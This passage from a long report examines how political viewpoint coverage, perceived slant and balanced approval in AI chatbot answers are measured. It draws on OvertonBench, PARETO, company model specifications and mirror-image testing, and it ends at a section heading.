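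A model's coverage on one kind of question is also a poor guide to its coverage on another. On the 15 political questions, o4-mini came first with 0.358 and DeepSeek V3 came last with 0.219. On the 45 other questions, DeepSeek V3 came first with 0.492 and o4-mini came second to last with 0.395. A developer who tested a model only on questions about family and work could badly misjudge how it handles politics.

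Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers also built an automatic version. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and that person's ratings of other answers, and had it predict how that person would rate a new answer. Three newer models scored 0.348 (Grok 4), 0.327 (GPT-5.1) and 0.188 (Gemini 3 Pro, the lowest of the eleven models) on the political questions using this method.

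These predictions are a weak basis for ranking models. They were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than guessing the average of the person's other ratings, which was off by 0.70. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they replaced human ratings with predictions for only one model at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven. If all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Much of the gap comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the grader ranked first and people ranked seventh. The researchers recommend using the automatic version to narrow down candidate models before a human study, which is safer than using it to publish a ranking.

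### Why invented views should earn nothing

A model can raise its coverage by padding its list of views, as happened when Fu and colleagues removed their uniqueness reward. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with a second measure, validity:

validity = human-supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

Suppose people hold six views on a question, and a model sets out five, four of which match views people hold. Its coverage is 4/6, or 0.67, and its validity is 4/5, or 0.80. If it then adds five positions that nobody holds, its coverage stays at 0.67 but its validity falls to 4/10, or 0.40. A test of coverage alone would not penalise the additions, although they would mislead the reader about what people disagree on.

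Testers also have to count a view and its paraphrases as one view. If the model in the example restated each of its four genuine views, counting the restatements separately would give eight supported views out of nine and raise validity to 0.89, even though the answer contained no new views. A uniqueness reward discourages this repetition, but it doesn't discourage invented views, since they can also be unique.

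The test's validity depends on how complete the list of human views is. A random sample of 60 people has about a 55% chance of missing a view held by 1% of the population. If a model mentioned a missed view, it would look as if the model had made it up. Testers should therefore ask more people whether they hold an unlisted view before penalising a model for mentioning it.

OvertonBench measures only coverage. Its participants rate whether an answer represents their own view, so an invented view lowers the score only if it displaces a real one or puts readers off. A model could still get a high OvertonScore while padding its answers with invented views.

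### Whether readers see a slant

An answer may represent several views and still seem to favour one of them. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied this by putting 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showing the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. Participants compared pairs of answers and judged their partisan slant, making 180,126 judgments in total, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*.

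Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that most participants saw the models as leaning left. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans perceived a stronger slant. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. On average, the models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

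Participants saw an Alibaba model's answer about the death penalty, for example, as left-leaning. The answer was that the United States should abolish the death penalty because doing so promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable. It left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter crime. A Google model's answer, which participants saw as neutral, gave strong arguments for both sides and mentioned that the states remain divided.

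Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then told the models to take a neutral stance. Participants perceived less slant in the new answers, rated them as better and said they would be more likely to use the model. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab. This is a large benefit from a short instruction, which a company could put in a system prompt. But the neutral answers also used more words like "complex", "balance" and "careful", so they may have become more cautious without representing more people's views.

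There is some evidence that models that seem more neutral have lower coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models on the 15 political questions that the two studies share, and found a correlation of −0.41 between perceived neutrality and coverage. The model with the best coverage on these questions, o4-mini, ranked as the second most slanted in the full perceived-slant study. The researchers suggest that a generic, centrist answer can look neutral because it leaves out minority views, while an answer that sets out several views can look biased.

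That explanation is plausible, but seven models are too few to establish it. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about 36% of the time. A comparison of two Meta models is also consistent with the explanation. Meta says that Llama 4 gives answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 does, yet Llama 3.3 had slightly higher coverage on both the political and the other questions. At the least, a developer cannot assume that reducing perceived slant will also improve coverage.

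### Is perceived slant real slant?

A survey of people's impressions can detect a tendency in a model's answers, but it can't determine whether there was a good reason for it. According to Harrison, Hall acknowledges that answers people consider neutral may not be factually correct, and vice versa. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing topics on which people often agree about the facts but disagree about values, such as the death penalty.

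People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This may explain part of the left-leaning slant that Republicans perceived, but it cannot easily explain why Democrats saw one too, because the effect would push them toward seeing neutral answers as right-leaning. The Democrats' agreement is the best evidence in the study that the answers themselves were slanted.

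After OpenAI defended its approach, the researchers told Fox Business that they were assessing how users perceive the models' default slant, not the companies' motives (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*). A later round makes this distinction look sensible. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) that Americans judged xAI's Grok to be the most left-leaning of the major models released by late summer 2025, even though Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had promised to make Grok politically neutral.

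Hall also found that Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant, although members of each party rated answers that leaned their way more highly than other people did. If this preference holds in everyday use, companies have less commercial reason for sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer toward what the user seems to want. However, the participants were rating answers in a survey, and people who use a chatbot every day might choose differently.

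### Maximum equal approval

An answer can seem unslanted because it says very little. A refusal favours neither party, but both sides may be unhappy with it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard, under which a neutral answer has to be about equally acceptable to both sides and as acceptable as possible.

Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the average approval that two opposing sides give to answer y when the request is x. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Maximum equal approval picks the answer on that frontier with the smallest gap:

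y* = the answer y on the frontier that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

If answers could vary smoothly from favouring one side to favouring the other, the frontier would contain exactly one point where both sides' approval is equal. But researchers can test only a few answers, so from the frontier of those tested, they pick the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

Stray and colleagues built PARETO, a dataset covering 20 disputed American policy issues. For each issue they took ten user prompts, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones on either side. They collected default responses from five models. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 argue for each side separately, then combine the two arguments into a balanced answer of at most 150 words. The balanced answer gave each side an equal-length paragraph and closed with the trade-offs,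 without taking a side.

The study had 7,434 American participants, who each considered four issues. For each issue, they stated their own position, read one answer about it without knowing which model had written it, and then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement), with 0.5 meaning neither agreement nor disagreement.

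Dividing people by issue instead of by party mattered because most participants held a mix of conservative and liberal positions, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty only loosely followed the left-right divide. For the overall results, the researchers labelled one side of each issue as the more conservative. The average approval scores were as follows.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
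|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The balanced answer and Grok's default response both have a gap of 0.01, so a test that measured only the gap would rate them as equally even. But both sides prefer the balanced answer by 0.08, so Grok's response is not on the frontier. GPT's default response is on the frontier of these averages because the only answer liberals like more is the liberal argument, which conservatives like much less. But GPT's response has a gap of 0.12, which makes it far less even than the balanced answer, the maximum equal approval answer in this table.

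GPT-5.4 wrote both the balanced answer and the GPT default response, so comparing those two rows also shows the effect of the balancing procedure. The procedure raised approval by 0.08 among conservatives and lowered it by 0.03 among liberals. The model could already write an answer that the two sides approved of much more equally, but it did not do so by default.

Stray and colleagues also applied the rule to each issue separately. The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other answer won on more than three. Grok's default response was on the frontier for just one issue. Liberals liked it more than conservatives did on abortion and affirmative action, while conservatives liked it more on deportation and taxes on the wealthy. Much of its apparent evenness comes from averaging these opposite leans. A developer who wants a fair model therefore has to check each issue, just as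 one matching a population has to check each group.

The scores are more modest than the phrase "maximum equal approval" suggests. Agreeing with the statement "I approve of this AI response" counts as 0.75, so an average of 0.68 is slightly below agreement. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, but averages above 0.70 were rare. People on opposing sides can accept the same answer, though many are lukewarm about it.

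The smallest-gap rule can also choose badly when there are few answers. Suppose one answer scores 0.60 and 0.62 with the two sides, and another scores 0.70 and 0.61. Both are on the frontier, and the rule picks the first because its gap is smaller. Yet the second would please one side much more and the other only slightly less. The worst-off rule that Chakraborty and colleagues use in training would pick the second, because its lower score is 0.61 and the first answer's is 0.60. Stray and colleagues also tried that rule, along with one based on the ratio of the scores, and found that the choice of rule made little difference to their results.

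### What balance costs

A company might worry that users will leave a balanced chatbot for one that agrees with them. PARETO roughly measures how much users prefer an argument for their own side. On average, conservatives rated the conservative argument 0.74 and the balanced answer 0.68, while liberals rated the liberal argument 0.75 and the balanced answer 0.69, a difference of 0.06 for each side. The difference was even smaller, at 2% or less, when participants rated whether the answer was fair.

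Balanced answers lose much more approval on some issues. Conservative approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberal approval fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. Since the balanced answers gave each side equal space, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapprove of including the other side at all. A participant who opposed school vouchers wrote that "There are not two sides of this coin". Better wording will not win over such a person, because they see an even-handed answer as a political position in itself.

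Still, only 4% of balanced answers received very low ratings across the seven statements, compared with 7% of default responses and 14% of one-sided arguments. Among people who disliked a balanced answer, about 10% complained of false balance.

Approval was also significantly lower for answers to politically or emotionally charged prompts than for answers to neutral ones, and it dropped most for default responses. In one charged prompt, a user said their neighbour had slammed the door on them while speaking Spanish, and asked whether immigration officers could arrest the neighbour. Tests that use only carefully worded survey questions may therefore overestimate how well a model satisfies people in ordinary use. A charged prompt also reveals the user's beliefs, which may lead a model to cover fewer views.

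However, the participants imagined an AI answering someone else's question, so they had less at stake than the person who asked it. Someone angry enough to write a loaded question may be less willing to hear the other side than a paid survey participant. The study also tested reactions to single answers, so it doesn't show how many users would leave after months of balanced ones. Participants who approved of an answer tended to say they would use the AI again, but that is only a stated intention.

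Equal approval could also be unfair if one side disliked AI in general. If conservatives rated every AI answer 0.10 lower than liberals did, a model could equalise approval only by leaning toward the conservative side. The PARETO results show little sign of this. The two sides gave nearly the same scores as each other, both to the argument for their own position (0.74 and 0.75) and to the balanced answer. Developers applying the rule in another setting would need to make the same comparison before treating a gap in approval as evidence of slanted answers.

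Critics of formal equality argue that treating two sides alike preserves the existing balance of power between them. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives the smaller side the same weight as the larger one, which favours minorities relative to their numbers. But the rule does not protect a minority whose members are spread across both sides, and neither does the consensus score behind the public's constitution.

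### When both sides approve of a wrong answer

Opposing sides can both approve of an answer that is inaccurate. Stray and colleagues limited PARETO to questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect the rule to encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they have not tested this and leave it to future work.

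The expectation is reasonable for errors that one side can recognise, but it fails for errors that neither side notices, since a false statistic does not lower approval if everyone believes it. The rule can also penalise a true statement. Suppose two answers on the minimum wage are identical, except that one adds an accurate figure that is awkward for supporters of an increase. If the figure lowers the supporters' approval from 0.68 to 0.60 and leaves the opponents' at 0.68, the rule favours the answer without it. A developer who trained a model for equal approval alone would teach it to leave such figures out.

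Participants' written comments give another reason for caution. Of the people who liked a default response, 24% mentioned its factual accuracy and 10% its use of evidence, compared with 13% and 3% of those who liked a balanced answer. This suggests that people approved of the balanced answers mostly for other reasons, such as the even presentation and respectful tone, though it does not show that those answers contained more errors. Testing accuracy requires checking the claims separately. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that a model should present the main perspectives when the evidence is mixed or the dispute is about values, and should state the answer when the evidence is overwhelming.

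### How length affects balance

Covering more views usually takes more words, as Lake and colleagues' results for Llama 2 suggested. A strict word limit can therefore leave room for only one side, so a test with such a limit may create some of the slant it measures.

The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated a Washington Post test of ChatGPT and got similar results with the newspaper's instructions, which included a 30-word limit. The share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without that limit, and to 34% without any of the system prompt, which had also told ChatGPT to write at the level of a ninth-grade student. Thirty words leave little room for two arguments, so a model under that limit often has to give just one. Which one it gives can still reveal a slant, but the result does not describe what users see when they set no limit.

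A developer also cannot solve the problem by making answers longer. The participants in OvertonBench held 17 distinct viewpoints on defunding the police. A 150-word answer that covered all of them would have fewer than nine words for each, and many users would not read a much longer one. Stray and colleagues point out that adding a perspective can raise a model's OvertonScore but never lower it, while in their own test it may reduce approval among people who object to that perspective or find the answer too long. Their word limit made the comparison between answers fairer, but it also means their results apply to short answers.

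Coverage and approval are therefore most useful when measured together, on answers of similar length. Neither study included the other's test, so it is unclear how many of the six viewpoints on gun control a two-sided balanced answer would cover. People with mixed positions might feel left out by an answer that gives one paragraph to each opposing side.

### Whose approval counts

All of these results come from Americans. OvertonBench and PARETO recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and conservatives were hard to find there. Stray and colleagues filled their quotas for liberals and moderates within days, then raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract more conservatives. Their sample also had more women than men and was fairly young, with an average age of 40. These imbalances probably matter less than sampling only Americans, since age,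 sex, ethnicity and employment had little effect on the ratings once the researchers accounted for people's positions on the issues.

The numbers would not carry over to other countries, because the disputed questions differ and some disputes have three or four large camps, which a comparison between two sides does not fit. The Electoral College, for example, is not a contested issue in France. The methods are easier to transfer. Maximum equal approval requires only a disputed question and enough people from each side to rate the answers, and Stray and colleagues explain how to extend it to more than two sides. OvertonBench derives its viewpoints from votes, so it does not depend on American party labels.

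Each new population would still need its own participants. Most of OvertonBench's questions come from a collection that people in many countries helped write, but only Americans supplied the views counted as answers. A model could represent all of those views on religion or parenting and still miss what most people in India or Nigeria think.

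## Which viewpoints should be included, and which treated as exceptions?

Few people want a chatbot to present the case for slavery beside the case against it, or to give equal space to the theory that the Earth is flat. So a developer who asks a model for several viewpoints also needs exceptions: questions the model answers with a single view despite disagreement, and views it leaves out of an otherwise balanced answer. Tests of coverage and approval depend on the same choice of exceptions. Bias in that choice can easily go unnoticed, since anyone can call a view they dislike false, fringe or dangerous.

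### Four grounds for an exception

Evidence is the easiest criterion to defend for deciding which viewpoints to include. An answer that treats the Earth's shape as an open question misinforms its readers. But evidence settles only factual claims, and people who agree to follow it can still disagree about what it shows. Stray and colleagues suspect that most factual disputes are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them.

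A developer can instead choose views by popularity, including any that enough people hold. This rule suits questions about values because the developer doesn't have to judge whether a view is right. But it also admits popular errors and can exclude a sound view that few people hold.

Under a rule of moral consensus, the model treats a moral question as settled once nearly everyone agrees on the answer, as they now do that slavery is wrong. The rule must specify whose agreement counts and at what date, because people in other places and periods have agreed on very different things.

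The last ground for excluding a view is harm, which can apply however true or popular the view is. The clearest case is incitement to imminent violence, which Stray and colleagues agree should be excluded, but they resist going much further. They argue that a dangerous idea is no longer fringe if enough people believe it to create a recognisable controversy, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy. This argument comes from political theory, and nobody has tested it on chatbots. A more immediate problem with a broad harm rule is that the two sides often disagree about what the harm is. For example, many opponents of abortion think that arguments for it lead to deaths, and many supporters think the same of arguments for a ban.

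### How four sets of rules word the exceptions

Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer combines suggestive evidence with wide support. They define a correct answer as one that someone can conclusively verify, or one that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with. They also allow further top-down restrictions, for example for safety. To apply the definitions, a developer could survey people, group their answers and keep those that pass a minimum level of support, though this would omit any answer the survey missed. The developer could instead list unreasonable answers and check whether the model gives any of them, but an unreasonable answer that nobody thought to list would pass the check.

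Both definitions are weak because they accept widespread agreement in place of evidence. A claim with no evidence counts as reasonable if enough people believe it, and a false claim could even count as correct if nearly everyone does. Looking for a correct answer first reduces this problem. Sorensen and colleagues introduce reasonable answers for questions that have no single established correct answer, so a model should turn to the range of opinion only if it finds no correct answer.

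In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says Claude should try to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. It does not specify whose consensus it means, and climate scientists, American voters and the world's population would agree on different things. Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for "most viewpoints" on request, but does not list the exceptions.

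OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives different guidance for different types of question. On factual questions, the model should favour the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should call fundamental human rights violations such as slavery and genocide wrong. Where no valid opposing view exists, it should avoid false neutrality. In OpenAI's example, the model should answer yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

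For everything else, OpenAI wants the model to describe significant views and give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". It does not explain how to weigh acceptance against evidence when a popular view has little evidence. These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

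Wikipedia's editors have used a similar rule, called due weight, for much longer. It gives each significant view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many ordinary people believe it. Views with very little support in those sources are left out of general articles. This keeps out popular errors, but it shifts the dispute to which sources are reliable.

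The companies' rules mostly govern default responses, so treating a viewpoint as an exception does not ban it. OpenAI's models should generally argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion if a user asks. This includes the claim that Stalin was a good leader, though the model may add a reminder that his regime killed millions. OpenAI also considers refusing to discuss a polarising topic a form of agenda, because refusing implicitly endorses the status quo.

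Testing outputs for bias also requires judging which viewpoints are legitimate. OpenAI's 2025 test of political bias counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so a grader must decide whether a view is legitimate before deciding whether leaving it out was biased.

### False balance and the opposite mistake

In the best-known study of false balance, from 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined how leading US newspapers had covered global warming and argued that the habit of quoting both sides had itself produced bias. Many articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes explained it, although the scientific evidence increasingly pointed to humans.

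Every sentence in such an article can be true. Suppose that 95 of 100 specialists accept a finding and 5 reject it. A reporter who quotes one person from each camp gives the dissenters half the quotations, ten times their share of the field. A chatbot that always gives each side one paragraph would make the same error on every question of this kind. Stray and colleagues used this format for their balanced answers, which is one reason it matters that they tested those answers only on disputes about values.

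Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that models were bad at this. Stating the level of support lets a model mention a minority view without exaggerating its weight. Readers learn more from being told that a small number of specialists reject a finding, and why the rest are unpersuaded, than from seeing one quotation from each side or only the majority's conclusion.

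Developers can also make the opposite mistake and treat an unresolved question as settled. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made. In May it stopped, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin. The removals were a mistake because the question was still open, whether or not the claim was true.

A simple calculation shows how the two risks trade off. Let p be the probability that the apparently settled view is right. If it is right, a balanced answer does harm B by spreading doubt. If it is wrong, a one-sided answer does harm C by hiding the truth. The one-sided answer has the lower expected harm when

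(1 − p) × C < p × B, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

If hiding the truth would be nine times as harmful as spreading doubt, the developer should be more than 90% sure before treating the question as settled. If it would be 99 times as harmful, the threshold rises to 99%. Even a rule about evidence therefore involves a value judgment, because people will disagree about how harmful each mistake is. Wrongly treating a question as settled may also take longer to correct, since users who never see the other view have less reason to complain. The evidence for human-caused warming is strong enough to pass any plausible threshold, but the evidence on many newer scientific questions is not.

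### Three questions put through the rules

The four sets of rules agree on easy cases and separate on hard ones. The table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Rules | Are humans warming the climate? | Should governments tax carbon? | Should a minority keep a legal right that most people oppose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues | Yes, if the model looks for a correct answer first | Several views | Both views, unless one has too little support |
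| Anthropic | Yes | Several views | Both views, unless nearly everyone agrees |
| OpenAI | Yes | Several views, weighted by acceptance and evidence | Yes, if removing it would violate a fundamental human right; otherwise both views |
| Wikipedia | Yes | Several views, weighted by reliable sources | Both views, weighted by reliable sources |

A rule based only on popularity would give the wrong result on whether humans are causing climate change wherever enough people doubt it. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) uses this question as a hard case for a fixed decision tree, because people interpret the tree's questions differently. The order of those questions can also cause the error. Climate science could get the balanced treatment if the first question is whether the topic is politically controversial, but not if it is whether the evidence is conclusive.

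Every rule calls for several views on the carbon tax, but evidence still limits what those views can contain. An opponent can argue that the tax would fall hardest on poorer households or that other countries would not follow. The model should not support either side with the claim that carbon dioxide has no effect on temperature. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposes that models separate factual claims from value judgments and tell users which policy follows if they value a particular thing. The separation is never clean, since people's values also affect which sources they find credible, but testers can still use it to check the factual sentences for accuracy and the arguments for coverage.

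The rules differ most on the third question, as the history of interracial marriage in the United States illustrates. In 1967 the Supreme Court struck down state bans on such marriages. In a Gallup poll the next year, only about 20% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people. A model that allotted space by popularity would have presented both views and given most of the space to opponents. In 1958, when Gallup found 4% approval, a minimum threshold of 5% would have excluded the case for these marriages altogether. Under Sorensen and colleagues' wording, the opposing view might have counted as correct, although their phrase "across various backgrounds" would have given the couples some protection if a developer had taken it seriously.

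Only an exception for fundamental rights gives the answer that most Americans now accept, regardless of what the polls showed. The United Nations had already included a right to marry without limitation due to race in its 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But a rights exception needs a list of rights, and the declaration also includes medical care and paid holidays. A model that treated every article as beyond dispute would take sides in current American arguments about health insurance and employment law.

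Fisher and colleagues' experiment shows how a model's results depend on the list. They wrote 48 questions based on the declaration and decided that a model should answer them directly. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. The models are now old, and GPT-4o classified the answers, with only 75% agreement when two people checked a small sample. A more lasting problem is that Claude's answers count as failures only if one accepts the researchers' list, and the researchers call their choice of desired answers subjective.

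### Opinion moves, and differs by country

By 2021, approval of marriages between Black and white people had reached 94% in Gallup's polling. Within one lifetime, a popularity rule would have treated this view as fringe, then as a minority position and finally as the consensus. A model also reflects the opinions in its training data until someone updates it, so what it treats as acceptable can lag behind public opinion. Updating is also risky, because a well-organised campaign can change what people say in public faster than it changes their minds.

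Differences between countries are harder to handle. The European Union requires its members to abolish the death penalty, while American states remain divided over it. A developer could fit the range of views to the user's country, but then two people who ask the same question could get different answers, and a user living under censorship might get only the range of views the government prefers. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model asked about Tiananmen Square should describe the 1989 protests and massacre and add that China censors discussion of them.

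Using a single range of viewpoints worldwide has the opposite problem, because it can make one culture's view the standard for everyone. Another of OpenAI's examples is the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The company wants the model to explain why communities value the council and what critics object to, and rejects an answer that says modern courts should probably replace it.

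Wu and Bodhwani warn that measuring opinion separately for each group can quickly leave samples too small. A survey of 1,000 people would include about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If half of them supported a policy, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way, too wide to tell whether most of the group favours it.

### Small minorities, fringes and views off the main axis

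Choosing which views to include doesn't settle how much space each one gets. Suppose that 70% of people hold one view, 25% a second and 5% a third, and that an answer has 200 words. If space is proportional to popularity, the views get 140, 50 and 10 words. Ten words are enough to name the third view but hardly enough to explain it. Equal space gives each view about 67 words. That may be fair to a religious minority, but it would be too much for a conspiracy theory with the same number of believers. A formula based only on popularity would treat the two the same. OvertonBench's weighted and unweighted scores differ because one weights views by popularity and the other weights them equally.

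Stray and colleagues describe a more principled way to choose the sides, based on the theory of justified representation. A developer decides how many positions, k, an answer will contain. In a population of n people, every group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar preferences is then guaranteed representation. A position is included because enough people hold it, regardless of how plausible it seems in the abstract.

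The number of positions in an answer, k, determines how large a group must be to be guaranteed a place. A group needs 10% of the population if the answer has ten positions, and half if it has two. A minority of 2% would be guaranteed a place only in an answer with 50 positions, which would be too long to be useful. The theory therefore protects large factions well, but a developer who wants to protect small minorities needs another reason to include them, such as that a policy affects them more than anyone else.

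A two-sided answer also omits views that do not lie between its two sides. PARETO showed that opinions on many issues, including the death penalty, only loosely follow the left-right divide. A model that presents the "liberal" and "conservative" cases on the death penalty could leave out conservatives who oppose executions because they do not trust the state with that power.

Asking for both sides of each issue, as PARETO did, solves only part of the problem. Some people oppose a carbon tax because they want no climate policy, and others because they want strict limits on emissions instead. An answer with one paragraph against the tax will probably give only one of these reasons, so one group of opponents would not recognise its own view. Developers can look for such gaps by asking people for their reasons as well as their positions.

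### Who decides

In practice, the developer usually decides, because it writes the guidelines and trains the model. It can act quickly and knows the product, but its staff may think alike, and it has a commercial interest in avoiding complaints from its largest groups of customers.

Companies have begun to consult outsiders. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how models should behave. They largely agreed with the *Model Spec*, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they did not. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations across the political spectrum. Such consultation can reveal objections that a company had missed, but the company still makes the decisions. OpenAI ran the survey and made the changes itself. A sample of about 1,000 people is also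 too small to represent small groups in every country.

Experts have the best claim to decide whether evidence is conclusive, but no similar claim on moral questions. A climatologist, for example, knows more than other people about warming but has no special authority on how much today's taxpayers owe future generations. Sorensen and colleagues add that expert review is hard to scale to the enormous range of questions users ask.

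A government can act without the companies' commercial incentives, and it answers to voters. But it also has a stake in which criticisms of it a chatbot treats as reasonable. Fisher and colleagues note that in the United States, rules restricting how companies moderate speech may violate the First Amendment, which protects companies' speech as well as individuals'.

The decision can also stay open, as it does on Wikipedia, where editors argue in public about what is fringe and anyone can challenge the result. Research on Wikipedia suggests that articles with many editors of opposing views are at least as neutral as comparable sources, while those with a few like-minded editors tend to reflect those editors' bias. This process is too slow for a chatbot, which has to answer new questions within seconds, but it could work for the written rules and a public list of exceptions.

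It makes sense to have experts judge the evidence, use surveys to find out how many people hold a view, and have representatives of the public debate which rights are beyond dispute. The developer still has to choose the experts, the surveys and the representatives, so it should publish those choices along with the rules.

### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher and colleagues argue that no set of rules can be fully neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not every political movement accepts. A moderate view is also a political position, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They argue that no one could confirm that a model was neutral, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hidden. They cite technical obstacles, including biased training data and raters. Because a model's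 answers vary from one attempt to the next, even a model that was neutral on average would sometimes give a slanted reply.

Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and describe eight ways developers can approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, where the model can refuse, offer related facts without answering, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label the bias. Three apply to a whole system, which can treat all users alike, reflect each user's own politics, or come with a public account of its leanings. The eighth is a market where users can choose among systems with different biases.

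Every option has a drawback. Refusal leaves people without information they may need, such as what their legal rights are. Giving related facts can carry a slant. For example, a model that answers a question about school funding with the current figure may seem to endorse that figure. A system that reflects its users' politics comes close to sycophancy. Labels help less than expected. The researchers cite evidence that biased models influence even people who know about the bias. A market of systems works only if the systems differ, and most current models lean the same way.

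Some philosophers reply that a limited kind of neutrality is possible. When justifying a policy, a model could avoid claiming that one way of life is better than another, if everyone accepts tolerance as the starting point. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this reply, and also concede that neutrality may be undesirable where one side's sources are less accurate, because treating both sides equally would then bring in worse information.

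Stray and colleagues avoid much of the argument by treating neutrality as a way to keep the trust of people who disagree. Researchers can measure that trust without finding a neutral point on the spectrum of opinion. They also argue that a neutral model can change people's minds, since a model that never did would have to hide the facts most likely to change them. Their approach still requires a value judgment about whose trust matters, and people who reject tolerance may never trust a model that gives their opponents a hearing.

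The impossibility argument is convincing against perfect neutrality, but some answers are still less slanted than others. In PARETO, GPT's balanced answers came much closer to equal approval than its default responses did. The eight approximations pose a more practical problem because they do not lie on one scale. A developer who can choose a different one for each topic could have the model refuse questions that embarrass one party and fully answer those that embarrass the other. Each reply might look defensible on its own, so only a comparison across many replies would reveal the slant.

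### Testing exceptions on mirror-image cases

Testers can make that comparison by drawing on Fisher and colleagues' idea of treating all users and topics alike. For example, they say a model asked how it feels about Donald Trump should express a similar sentiment when asked about Barack Obama. Anthropic's test of Claude likewise compares answers to requests from opposing political sides. Testers can check exceptions the same way, by comparing cases that fall under the same rule but help different sides.

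First, the developer has to write the rule without naming a party or a topic, for example "give one answer when the evidence is conclusive". Testers then collect claims that meet the rule's condition and appeal to each side. The claim that humans are not warming the climate appeals more to the right, while the claim that nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity than coal is more likely to appeal to the left. Both are false, so a model that rejects the first outright but calls the second a matter of debate is applying the rule unevenly.

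Testers can check how a system applies the rights exception by varying which minority is unpopular. They might ask whether a small conservative religious community should keep the right to run its own schools when most voters object, and whether same-sex couples should keep the right to marry in a country where most people oppose it. The two rights are not identical, so a difference in the system's answers to one pair of questions proves little, but a consistent difference across many pairs would be much stronger evidence of bias.

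Suppose testers find 40 conclusively false claims popular with the left and 40 popular with the right, matched for the strength of the evidence against them. If a model rejects 36 of the right's claims (90%) and 24 of the left's (60%), the rule is acting as a political filter, even if nobody intended it to. A raw count of exceptions in everyday use would be weaker evidence. If a model corrects the right three times as often as the left, the cause could be bias, but users could also have asked about more false claims from the right that month. A developer who forced the counts to match would have to leave some errors uncorrected or "correct" true claims.

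Mirror-image testing has two limits. First, someone has to judge which cases match, and that judgment can have the same bias as the original rule. Testers can reduce this problem by letting people from each side nominate cases, since they are the most likely to notice which of their opponents' errors a model misses. Second, a bad rule can pass if the model applies it consistently. For instance, a model that treated every moral question as closed once 60% of people agreed would exclude the views of conservative and liberal minorities alike, and the test would not detect this.

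## How do tests with opposing prompts detect political slant?

Mirror-image requests can test a model's ordinary political answers as well as its exceptions. If one user wants an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another wants one against them, the two essays should be equally good, though neither has to be balanced. Someone who reads only one cannot tell whether the model would have argued the other side equally well. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built an automated test that varies the political side of a request.

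### Anthropic's paired prompts

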